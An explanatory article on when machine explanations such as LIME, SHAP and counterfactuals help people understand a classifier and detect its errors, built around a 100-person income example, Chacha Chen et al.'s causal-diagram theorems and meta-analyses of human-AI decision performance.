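# When Explanations of a Model Help People Understand It and Notice Its Errors

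## Background: a task, a model that errs, and explanations of its predictions

An explanation of a machine prediction is a display, shown with the prediction, that conveys something about how the model arrived at it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that designs such displays, have mostly hoped that people who can see why a model gave an answer will make better use of that answer. Whether they do depends on what they need to understand, which could be how the model decides, what the right answer is, or where the model goes wrong. A person can understand one of these without understanding the others.

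Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that take a description of a case and return one of a fixed set of labels. The description consists of features, such as a patient's symptoms or a loan applicant's salary, and the label might be "flu" or "will repay". Developers usually build a classifier by fitting it to past cases whose labels they know. Typically, a doctor, judge or loan officer looks at the case and the model's prediction, sometimes with an explanation, and makes the final decision.

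### One hundred people and a model that goes by age

Suppose the task is to predict whether someone's income is high or low from their education and age, each of which is also either high or low. In a population of 100 people, everyone with high education has a high income and nobody else does. The model, however, bases its predictions on age. It is still fairly accurate because education and age are mostly either both high or both low in this population.

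| Education | Age | People | Correct label, f(X) | Model's prediction, g(X) | Error, z(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 40 | High income | High income | 0 |
| High | Low | 10 | High income | Low income | 1 |
| Low | High | 10 | Low income | High income | 1 |
| Low | Low | 40 | Low income | Low income | 0 |

The letters f, g and z come from Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. The *task decision boundary*, f, is the true rule that links each input X to its correct label, here "high education means high income". The *model decision boundary*, g, is the rule the model uses to predict a label for each input, here "high age means high income". *Model error*, z(X), is 1 if f(X) differs from g(X) and 0 otherwise. If each case is pictured as a point on a plane, each rule is a boundary line between the labels, and the errors lie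 in the area between the two lines. Real tasks are less exact, since many educated people earn little. Chacha Chen et al. use exact rules because they are easier to understand, but also allow a probabilistic reading.

The model is right about 80 people and wrong about exactly the 20 with mixed profiles. Someone who has learned that the model uses only age knows g completely and can predict the model's output for all 100 people. But knowing that the model uses age doesn't establish whether income depends on age, so she can't yet identify which predictions are wrong. If she also learned that the model is 80% accurate, she would know that it makes 20 errors but not which people it gets wrong. Someone who knows only f can label all 100 people correctly without a model, but doesn't know what this model will predict for a young graduate.

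When there are only two labels, a person who sees the model's prediction can work out f from z, or z from f. If the model predicts low income and the person knows that this is an error, the correct label must be high, so spotting errors is equivalent to doing the task. With ten possible labels, knowing that a prediction is wrong rules out only one of them. Knowledge of g is not linked to f and z in this way, and experimenters test it separately, for instance by asking people to guess what the model will output.

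### When a person and a model decide together

A person working with a model can do better or worse than either would alone. *Complementary performance* means that the two together outperform both the person alone and the model alone. This is a demanding standard. If the person in the income example would get 70 cases right unaided, copying the model would raise her score to 80, but that only matches the model's own score.

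Her final score is 80, plus the number of wrong predictions she overrules, minus the number of right predictions she overrules, so to score above 80 she has to overrule more wrong predictions than right ones. General suspicion of the model does not help. If she reverses ten predictions at random, she will on average fix two errors and spoil eight correct answers, for a score of 74. *Overreliance* is following the model's prediction when it is wrong, which here means accepting its answer for people with mixed profiles. *Underreliance* is rejecting a prediction that is right. To produce complementary performance, an explanation therefore has to help her tell the 20 wrong predictions from the 80 right ones.

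### What the explanations show

*Feature-based explanations* display how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Two methods dominate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, say by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple surrogate model s, usually a linear one, to the outputs, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Formally, LIME looks for the s that minimises

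L(g, s, π) + Ω(s),

where L measures how badly s matches the model g near the case, π determines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of words with a non-zero weight. The weights in s are the explanation.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, splits the prediction itself into parts. It starts from a base value, the model's average output before any feature is in view, and tracks how the expected output moves as the features come in one at a time. Since the size of each move can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. The results are Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Added to the base value, they give exactly the model's output. (Both papers write f for the model and g for the explanation, so their formulas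 look reversed next to those of Chacha Chen et al.)

In the income example, "high" is coded as 1 and "low" as 0. Half the population has high age, so the model's average output, the base value, is 0.5. If the features are treated as independent, a common simplification, each feature's contribution in a linear model equals its weight times the difference between its value and its average (value minus average). Age has weight 1 and average 0.5, so it contributes +0.5 for an older person and −0.5 for a younger one. Education has weight 0, so it contributes nothing. A person who sees these numbers correctly learns that the model bases its predictions on age.

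Without the simplification, education gets a nonzero contribution even though the model never uses it. Of the 50 people with high education, 40 are also older, so learning that someone has high education raises the model's expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, education's contribution is +0.15 for anyone with high education. Neither version of the calculation uses anyone's actual income.

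*Example-based explanations* show similar past cases. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses two simple versions with a model that reads chest X-rays. One shows the nearest past case with the same predicted label, and the other shows the nearest one with a different predicted label. For a young graduate in the income example, the explanation might show a few other young graduates whom the model also placed in the low-income group. Only some designs show the past cases' true labels next to the predicted ones.

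*Counterfactual explanations* describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have offered her one if it had been £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, although they note that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than the single closest one. They also note that a counterfactual describes what the system "believes", and that those beliefs "need not reflect reality". For the young graduate, "Had you been older, the model would have predicted a high income" is true of g but useless as a statement about her income, which is already high and doesn't depend on her age.

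### Expected gains and measured ones

Early hopes for these methods were high. Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has flu. LIME marks the patient's sneezing and headache as support for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can then judge whether to trust the result. In a real case, a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but the explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. Readers can see the problem only because they know what the words mean. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this dependence, writing that people usually have prior knowledge of the domain and can use it to accept or reject a prediction.

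Results from experiments on people's decisions were much less consistent. Chacha Chen et al. summarise them as "mixed and even negative results", and in their theory they try to identify what the helpful cases have in common. Their central claim is that someone with no knowledge of the task cannot detect a model's errors from an explanation drawn only from the model.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of the older experiments. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a difference in performance measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g, which is unrelated to the model g). On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone,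 whichever was better (interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse). So in the typical experiment, AI helped people but did not produce complementary performance.

Explanations made no visible difference to this shortfall. For 142 of the 370 effect sizes, participants saw an explanation, and the combination fell 0.25 short of the better partner, compared with 0.21 for the other 228. The difference is not statistically significant. The comparison is also between different experiments, with different tasks and models, so it could hide benefits in some settings and harms in others.

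Who was better at the task did matter. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that kept the AI's accuracy at 73% across tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to copy the AI's answers. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. Their data do not test this hypothesis directly, but it is a reason to examine what people themselves know about the task.

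A cleaner test of explanations compares people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled such comparisons from classification experiments, drawing on 27 articles in all. Adding the explanation improved task performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). Prediction and explanation together improved it by 0.52 compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction. The 0.09 may be an overestimate, since the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest. The effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactual ones, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag left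 out studies that asked participants to predict the model's output, so these figures measure how well people did the task, not how well they understood the model.

An average effect near zero can hide changes in both directions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants relied on the AI more when its prediction came with a language model's explanation. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. In the income example, such overreliance would mean that the person accepts more of the model's answers, including those for the 20 mixed profiles.

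Newer AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 effect sizes that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an effect size of 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. This finding is exploratory, and the gains are ambiguous because people could also improve by copying a stronger model more often.

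*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that explanations help when people also receive outcome feedback, meaning that they learn the correct answer after each case. It re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 synthesis according to whether participants had received this feedback. With explanations but no feedback, the person and model together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. With both, they scored 0.30 above, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with feedback, and none varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. A benefit from feedback is still plausible, because someone who hears the correct answer after every case is learning about f and z directly, and can find out from experience which explanations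 tend to accompany a mistake.

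## Human understanding of task, model and error, drawn as a causal diagram

Chacha Chen et al. distinguish the functions f, g and z, which exist whether or not anyone understands them, from a person's beliefs about them, written f^H, g^H and z^H. For every case, f^H gives the label she would choose herself, g^H gives the output she expects from the model, and z^H gives her view of whether that output is wrong. For a single case X, Y is the correct label, Ŷ is the model's prediction, and Z is whether the prediction is an error. Her beliefs about these are Y^H, Ŷ^H and Z^H.

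All of these beliefs come from H, her *task-specific intuition*, which is whatever she already knows or believes about the task, right or wrong. H would include the belief that education pays, but not the ability to read a bar chart of feature weights, because that ability is just as useful for any other task.

In the income example, suppose she correctly believes that income depends on education, and assumes that the model uses education too. Her f^H is right about all 100 people and her g^H about 80. A colleague believes that income depends on age and that the model uses age. He can predict the model's output for everyone, but labels only 80 people correctly. Neither expects the model to make any errors, so they have the same z^H, although she is wrong about the model and he is wrong about income. Their z^H is 80% accurate because the model is right about 80 people, yet neither would catch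 any of its 20 mistakes. A test of z^H therefore has to score the model's correct and incorrect predictions separately.

A belief about errors need not follow from beliefs about the task and the model. For example, someone may have heard that the model does badly on young graduates without knowing what they earn.

Which function matters most depends on a person's role. Doctors, judges and loan officers mainly need a better f^H. A patient also cares about f, but a defendant or a rejected loan applicant may care more about g and z, because to appeal they have to show that the model got their case wrong. Developers look for errors to change g, and auditors check whether g and z comply with the law.

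### How experimenters measure understanding

An experimenter can't observe f^H, g^H or z^H directly and has to infer them from people's answers. The simplest test of g^H is to ask participants to guess the model's output, for example from a defendant's profile and an explanation. Some experimenters instead alter the input and ask what the model would now predict, or ask participants to find an alteration that would change the output. In coarser tests, participants say which feature influenced the model most, or which words a developer should remove from a text classifier's input.

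Studies usually measure f^H as accuracy with assistance, meaning how often participants answer correctly after seeing the model's prediction and often an explanation. They usually measure z^H as agreement with the model, ideally counted separately for right and wrong predictions.

Chacha Chen et al. used these categories to sort 32 papers that tested machine explanations on people, the oldest from 2009 and most from 2018 or later. They know of no quantitative measure of behaviour that falls outside the three. Feature-based explanations were the most common kind, and participants usually saw the model's prediction. Experimenters who hid it were mostly testing g^H, since guessing the model's output is only a test if participants can't see it. Few papers measured both how well people understood the model and how well they did the task, so most of the evidence that explanations help people understand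 a model comes from different experiments and different participants than the evidence on decisions.

The survey leaves out people's ratings of their own understanding, which can differ from how well they perform. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who saw an AI's decisions with an explanation of its confidence got 82.5% of their classifications right, compared with 78% in the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the AI.

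Behavioural measures can mislead too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Neither measure alone shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. In the income example, someone who agrees with the model on 80 of the 100 people could score 100 by overruling its 20 wrong predictions, or 60 by overruling 20 right ones. Someone could score 80 by copying the model every time, or by overruling ten wrong predictions and ten right ones.

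Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments therefore answered once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. Experimenters can then count how often someone who started out wrong switches to the AI's correct answer (*relative AI reliance*), and how often someone who started out right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong (*relative self-reliance*). These counts leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, which would otherwise look like reliance.

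### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

The choice of measure would matter less if people who can predict a model also made better decisions with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on prediction carry over to decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of plates of food. The question for each plate was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients, and a simulated AI answered it incorrectly for six of the 24 plates.

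The AI's explanations were either four photographs of plates it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds could expose a mistake. In one case, the photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the list included avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and guessed what the AI would decide. They predicted its decision correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, they predicted its decision correctly 40% of the time with photographs and 41% with lists.

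In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, without being told the answer. They were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Overall accuracy again did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. When the recommendation was wrong, however, people whose explanations used photographs still got 63% of the answers right, compared with 48% for people whose explanations used lists. The prediction experiment had not revealed this difference in catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

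People's preferences were no better a guide. In the prediction experiment, 62% said they would rather work with the AI that showed photographs. In the decision experiment, 63% preferred the AI that gave lists, although they caught fewer of its errors.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People must study the explanation to guess the AI's output, but when judging a plate of food they can skip it and accept the recommendation. When 11 people were asked to think aloud while making decisions, eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction experiment. The result is only suggestive with so few participants, but talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations more closely.

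The experiments compared kinds of explanation rather than individuals, so they do not show whether the people who predict an AI best also decide best with it. They do show that two kinds of explanation can produce equal results on tests of g^H and still differ considerably in their effect on z^H. The gains in the decision experiment were modest by the standard of complementary performance, because someone who always copied the AI would have scored 75%.

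### Arrows, blocked paths and colliders

To work out how these beliefs could influence each other, Chacha Chen et al. adapt causal diagrams, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B, which makes A a *parent* of B. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no direct influence.

A procedure called *d-separation* identifies which variables in a diagram can carry information about each other. It traces every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether something blocks each path. If every path is blocked, the variables are independent, meaning that learning one gives no information about the other.

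Knowing the middle variable blocks two kinds of path that are otherwise open. The first is a *chain*, A → B → C. If a participant copies the model, the model's rule affects its prediction, which affects her answer. Anyone who knows the prediction learns nothing more about her answer from studying the rule. The second is a *fork*, A ← B → C, where B affects both A and C. In the income example, a person's profile determines both her income and the model's prediction. Across the population, learning that the model predicts a high income raises the chance of a high income from 50% to 80%. But all ten young graduates have a high income and get a prediction of low income, so among people with that profile the prediction carries no information about income.

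A *collider*, A → B ← C, works the other way round. The path between A and C is blocked until B is known. For example, two people each toss a fair coin, and a bell rings if the coins land differently. Seeing only the first coin doesn't help you predict the second. But if you see heads on the first coin and hear the bell, you know the second is tails.

Model error, Z, works like the bell. It is 1 when Y and Ŷ differ, so it is a collider between them. If there are only two labels, you can therefore work out Y from Ŷ and Z.

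### The base diagram

The base diagram has one part for the world and one for the person:

World: X –f– Y, X –g→ Ŷ, Y → Z ← Ŷ

Person: H → f^H, g^H, z^H, which turn X into Y^H, Ŷ^H, Z^H

The functions f and g sit on the lines they control, and Chacha Chen et al. treat g as a parent of Ŷ. This departs slightly from standard diagrams, which leave such functions implicit, but it lets them ask what a person knows about g itself. The line between X and Y has no arrowhead because the causal direction varies by task. A disease causes its symptoms, for example, whereas education may cause a higher income. In both cases, knowing X blocks the path from Y through X to Ŷ. The diagram also leaves out how the model was trained, so it has no arrow from f to g, although developers usually train g to approximate f.

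The two parts share only X. No arrow leads from f or g to H, so for a given case, the person's beliefs are independent of the correct label, the prediction and the error. Those beliefs can still be accurate, as with the colleague who believes that income depends on age and would label 80 people correctly. But if income came to depend on something else, his answers would stay the same, because the diagram includes no way for him to learn of the change. The base diagram leaves out any knowledge people have of their tasks so that researchers have to add it as an explicit assumption.

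Dashed lines without arrowheads connect the three beliefs Y^H, Ŷ^H and Z^H, since any of them might shape the others and experimenters can't observe which does. A doctor who is sure the patient has flu may conclude that a model that predicts something else is wrong. Another doctor distrusts the model on elderly patients and changes her diagnosis for that reason. To make progress, researchers have to replace the dashed lines with arrows, either by assuming something about the person or by changing what the person sees.

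### The show operator

Chacha Chen et al. write show(Ŷ) for displaying the model's prediction to the person. Displaying it adds an arrow from Ŷ to Ŷ^H and removes every other arrow into Ŷ^H, because she no longer has to guess the output from her intuitions. If she is rational, Ŷ^H now equals Ŷ.

Pearl's *do* operator also represents an intervention, but it sets the value of a variable. For a young graduate, do(Ŷ = high) would overwrite the model's output with "high income" regardless of her age, turning a wrong prediction into a right one. show(Ŷ) would leave the wrong prediction unchanged and display it on the participant's screen. The *show* operator can also add something new to the diagram, such as an explanation, E.

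Showing participants a prediction also differs from conditioning on it. Suppose participants label all 100 people without help, and a researcher then examines only their answers for the 50 whom the model places in the low-income group. The researcher has conditioned on Ŷ, but the participants never saw the predictions and might have answered differently if they had. Chacha Chen et al. describe answers given with and without the predictions as coming from distinct processes.

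The operator is mostly shorthand. They note that one can rewrite it as an ordinary intervention on a switch that is on when the person sees the prediction and off when she doesn't. An experimenter sets this switch by randomly assigning participants to see the prediction or not.

The assumption of rationality is harmless for a one-word prediction, which almost anyone will read correctly, but much less safe for an explanation. If Buçinca and colleagues are right that people making real decisions often skip the explanation, then displaying E does not ensure that they take it in. The effect of an explanation in the theory is therefore an upper limit on its effect in practice.

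### Tasks that people already know how to do

Chacha Chen et al. also distinguish tasks by whether people know the correct answers, an idea they take from *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020). In an *emulation task*, people already know the correct answers and the model imitates them. For example, developers who want a model to recognise objects in photographs ask people to label the photographs and treat their labels as the truth. In a *discovery task*, people do not reliably know the answers, and the labels come from what happened in the world, such as whether a defendant on bail went on to commit a crime.

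Lai and colleagues used a discovery task in their experiments, which was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their data were 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple linear classifier identified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly. People identified only about 60% correctly without the model's help, even after a tutorial on the patterns it had found, and just over 70% with that help. In such tasks, a model may pick up patterns that people don't know about or find counterintuitive. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is why experimenters mostly choose discovery tasks, since people need little help with the other kind.

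The distinction between emulation and discovery is one of degree. Lai and colleagues note that a model emulating experts can lead to discoveries for novices. If radiologists' readings define the correct label for an X-ray, the task is emulation for a radiologist and discovery for a medical student. The right diagram for a dataset can therefore depend on who takes part, and Chacha Chen et al. leave the choice of diagram to the experimenter.

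In the diagram, emulation means that f^H matches f, so Y^H always equals Y. Like show(Y), this adds an arrow from Y to Y^H and removes all other arrows into Y^H. With the prediction either shown or hidden, there are four cases.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation task | She knows the correct label but has to guess the output and whether it is wrong | She knows the label, the output and whether it is wrong |
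| Discovery task | She has to guess all three | She knows the output but has to judge the label and whether the output is wrong |

Errors are obvious in an emulation task once the prediction is on the screen. The person believes that there is an error if her label differs from the output she sees. Her label is the correct one and the output is the real one, so

Z^H = 1 if Y^H ≠ Ŷ^H, which is the same as 1 if Y ≠ Ŷ, which is Z.

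Anyone who sees that a model has labeled a photograph of a dog "cat" knows that the model is wrong. An explanation can't help them notice that error, but it may help a developer work out which other photographs the model will get wrong.

If the prediction is hidden, an auditor still knows that the photograph shows a dog, and this can influence both what she expects the model to output and whether she expects an error. Those two expectations can also influence each other. She might suspect that the model fails on blurred photographs and therefore expect a wrong label, or she might expect "cat" for a particular reason and conclude that the model will be wrong.

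In a discovery task with the prediction hidden, nothing is fixed, so the base diagram is unchanged and one can't conclude anything about how the person's beliefs are related. Showing the prediction fixes Ŷ^H but leaves the line between Y^H and Z^H dashed. Most assisted decisions that matter, such as those on bail, are of this kind.

The two experiments by Buçinca and colleagues belong in opposite corners of the table. In the prediction experiment, participants saw the true fat content and guessed the AI's answer, as in an emulation task with the prediction hidden. In the decision experiment, they saw the AI's answer and judged the fat content, as in a discovery task with the prediction shown. On plates where the AI was wrong, participants in the prediction experiment guessed its answer correctly only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. This may be because they could see the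 correct answer and expected the AI to give it.

### Why decisions can't reveal which belief came first

When people make better decisions with explanations, researchers often attribute this to the explanations helping them sense when the model was wrong, which the diagram shows as an arrow from Z^H to Y^H. But people could also have become better at the task itself and recognised the model's errors as a result, which is an arrow from Y^H to Z^H. Chacha Chen et al. argue that in a discovery task with the prediction shown, observational data cannot distinguish between these two directions without further assumptions.

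Suppose Ana and Ben both see the model's predictions in the income example. Ana has heard that the model is unreliable on young graduates but doesn't know what they earn. When it predicts a low income for one of them, she reverses the prediction and answers "high", the only other label. Ben has no opinion about the model but believes that graduates earn well, so he answers "high" and concludes that the model must be wrong. Both follow the model for everyone else. They therefore overrule the same ten predictions, give identical answers on all 100 people and score 90, although Ana started from a belief about error and Ben from a belief about the task.

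Asking Ana and Ben whether each prediction is wrong would not distinguish them, because with two labels their answers to that question would also match. If there were ten labels and the model gave a wrong one, Ana would know only that this label was wrong, so she would often pick another wrong one, and her record would differ from Ben's.

Randomly assigning participants to see an explanation or not doesn't solve the problem either. It can establish that the explanation changed their decisions, but not which belief changed first. This matters to designers, who should look for better warning signs if people improve because they sense errors better, but might find it more useful to teach the task directly if people improve because they learn about it.

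The two-step method gives some extra information by asking people for an answer before they see the prediction. Ben would already say "high" for a young graduate, while Ana could only guess. But when someone starts out wrong and then switches to the model's correct answer, we can't tell whether she decided that the model is reliable on this case or the prediction changed her mind about the task. Asking for an answer first can also change the behaviour being studied. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. Committing to an answer may make people examine the recommendation more carefully.

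### Beliefs that change from case to case

Everything so far concerns *local* understanding, which is what a person believes about a single case. *Global* understanding is how well f^H, g^H and z^H match the real functions across all cases. Chacha Chen et al. acknowledge that global understanding is often the real goal, but they mostly treat a person's rules as fixed, so she judges the last case the same way as the first. In an appendix, they sketch a version of the diagram in which beliefs change over time.

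The diagram repeats for each case t. An arrow from the prediction Ŷ_t to the intuition H_t represents what the person takes in from seeing the prediction, and an arrow from H_t to H_(t+1) carries her intuition over to the next case. H then generates new versions of f^H, g^H and z^H.

In debugging, for example, a developer who checks an image classifier sees at once whether each label is right. Finding one dog labelled "cat" is of little use in itself, because she wants to know how far the problem extends, whether it needs fixing and whether she can fix it. To find out, she has to revise her understanding of the model (g^H) and of its errors (z^H) as the cases accumulate. An explanation can help her do this even though every individual error is obvious. In the religion classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, the words "Posting" and "Host" pointed to a whole class of likely failures.

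A judge who sees a risk score for each defendant, by contrast, may wait months for the outcome or never learn it. She can still learn about g from the predictions alone. In the income example, a participant who sees the model's prediction for one person with each of the four profiles can tell that the model bases its predictions on age, but she learns nothing about who actually earns well. With outcome feedback, she would also see the four true incomes and would then know f and z completely.

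Participants who thought aloud in Buçinca and colleagues' study kept revising their view of the AI. When they understood a mistake and found it reasonable for an AI to make, they remained fairly trusting. A mistake that didn't fit the earlier ones reduced their trust more. One participant had decided that the AI relied on shape and colour, but had also seen it identify other desserts correctly and couldn't see why it failed on this one.

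Such learning makes the order of beliefs even harder to establish, because the order can change during a single experiment. Ben might begin by overruling the model on young graduates because of what he thinks they earn. After a few of these cases, he may decide the model is unreliable on young people in general and start to doubt its predictions for those without much education, which are correct. His belief about the task would shape his view of the model at first, and that view would later shape his answers. An average over all his cases would mix the two effects. Chacha Chen et al. note that one could identify the direction by assuming that people don't update between cases, but that assumption is hard to defend for someone who works with the same model all day. Experiments seldom track the change. Raees and Papangelis found that most of those they reviewed measured reliance one interaction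 at a time, with little attention to how it develops.

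## Why an explanation alone cannot reveal a model's error

Chacha Chen et al. add explanations to their diagram based on how researchers produce them. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all generate explanations from the model, so they add the chain g → e(g) → E, where e(g) is the procedure and E is the explanation it returns for the case X. Once the person sees E, it can influence her beliefs.

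The diagram has no arrow between E and H, her task-specific intuition. Designers build some assumptions about people into their methods, for instance that nobody can take in a thousand feature weights, so a short list is better. But such assumptions apply equally to loans and X-rays and don't help determine the right answer for either.

### Theorem 1: an explanation can help people predict the model

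By Theorem 1, when a person doesn't see the model's prediction, an explanation derived from g alone can improve her understanding of the model decision boundary. That is, it can raise the correlation between the output she expects, Ŷ^H, and the model's actual output, Ŷ.

The proof compares the diagram before and after the explanation. Before, the only connection between Ŷ and Ŷ^H runs through the case itself, and knowing X blocks it. The explanation opens a second path:

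Ŷ ← g → e(g) → E → Ŷ^H

This path is a fork at g followed by a chain. Knowing X doesn't block it, so her expectation can now vary with the model's actual output. Suppose she has to guess the output for a young graduate, and the model might rely on age or education. She can't tell which from the profile alone, but she can from a display in which age contributes −0.5 and education contributes nothing. This reasoning doesn't involve the true rule f, so the theorem covers both emulation and discovery tasks.

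Under the theorem, an open path makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it, and some explanations can leave even an ideal reader guessing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that share two properties with SHAP. The contributions add up to the difference between the output and the base value, and if a model simply sums separate effects of its features, each contribution depends only on that feature's own effect. The paper proves that two models as flexible as neural networks can have identical contributions for a case and still behave quite differently near it. A reader therefore can't count on the contributions to predict better than a coin toss whether raising a feature would raise the output. Most methods do give the right answer for linear models, and for other models the paper recommends running the model many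 times on altered inputs.

Readers also limit what an explanation can reveal. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a task about which nobody could have prior knowledge. Its 200 participants saw unlabelled, jagged curves, each with one meaningful peak (class A) or one meaningful valley (class B) among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked the relevant stretch of each curve but not the class it indicated. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning after each guess how a simulated AI had classified the curve, and then predicted its classifications of 20 more without feedback.

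When the heatmap marked exactly the right stretch, participants predicted the AI correctly 69% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. When only 70% of the marked area was right, they predicted it correctly 54% of the time. So people with no knowledge of the task learned about the AI from accurate explanations, which is consistent with Theorem 1. But even with accurate heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern afterwards. The simulated AI was always right by design, so we can't tell from this experiment whether anyone would have noticed an error.

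### Theorem 2: an explanation adds nothing about the task or the error

When people can see the model's prediction, they don't need to guess it, so Theorem 2 concerns the task decision boundary (f) and model error (z). It states that an explanation derived only from g cannot improve a person's understanding of either one beyond what the prediction itself contributes.

For emulation tasks the proof is short, since anyone who sees the prediction already knows whether it is wrong.

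The proof for discovery tasks has two steps. The first uses d-separation to show that knowing both g and X blocks every path from E to Y or Z, since each path passes through one of them. Anyone who had the whole model and the case could calculate the explanation herself, so she would learn nothing new from receiving it. The second step deals with what the model might contain beyond its prediction. Chacha Chen et al. assume that Ŷ is the best prediction g can give for X. Someone with no intuitions about the task can then do no better than follow the model, and the explanation gives her no reason to depart from it.

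In the income example, the simple version of SHAP displays "low income: age −0.5, education 0" both for young graduates and for young people without much education. The model is wrong about all ten of the graduates and right about all 40 of the others.

The version of SHAP that allows for the overlap between education and age gives the two people different numbers. The graduate gets −0.65 for age and +0.15 for education, and the other person gets −0.35 and −0.15. But their profiles already show that they differ, and the numbers don't show which of them the model has got wrong. If income depended on age instead of education, every one of these displays would be the same, and the model would make no errors. A reader therefore can't tell from the displays whether the model makes 20 errors or none.

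It follows directly that complementary performance is impossible in discovery tasks without extra assumptions about human intuitions (Corollary 2.1). If the model alone scores 80 out of 100 and the person's best policy is to follow it, the two together also score 80. She might beat the model by luck on a few cases, but she has no policy that she could expect to beat it. Guo and colleagues derive a related limit from David Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information, without using causal diagrams.

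### The alien and the word "basketball"

Chacha Chen et al. illustrate both theorems with an alien who has to sort texts by topic without understanding any human language. A model assigns a text to the sports category, and the explanation highlights "basketball". The alien can learn from this that the model associates that string with sports, the gain Theorem 1 allows. But the alien sees the word only as a string of bits and cannot judge whether it is a good reason to call a text sports, so it learns nothing about where the model errs.

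The model might put two texts in the sports category because of this word, one a match report and the other an article about the finances of a company that makes basketballs. A human reader would see the second as a likely mistake because she knows what the rest of the article is about. The highlighting is the same in both, so the alien would have to treat them alike.

On some tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, people are almost as ignorant as the alien. Chacha Chen et al. suggest that people's lack of useful intuition limited how much explanations could help them on that task.

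### Explanations that draw on more than the model

The proofs assume that an explanation comes from g alone, which is not strictly true of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that SHAP also needs a baseline, usually the distribution of the training data, against which it measures each feature's contribution. The +0.15 for education came from that baseline, so this explanation does contain a fact about the world, namely that education and age tend to go together in this population.

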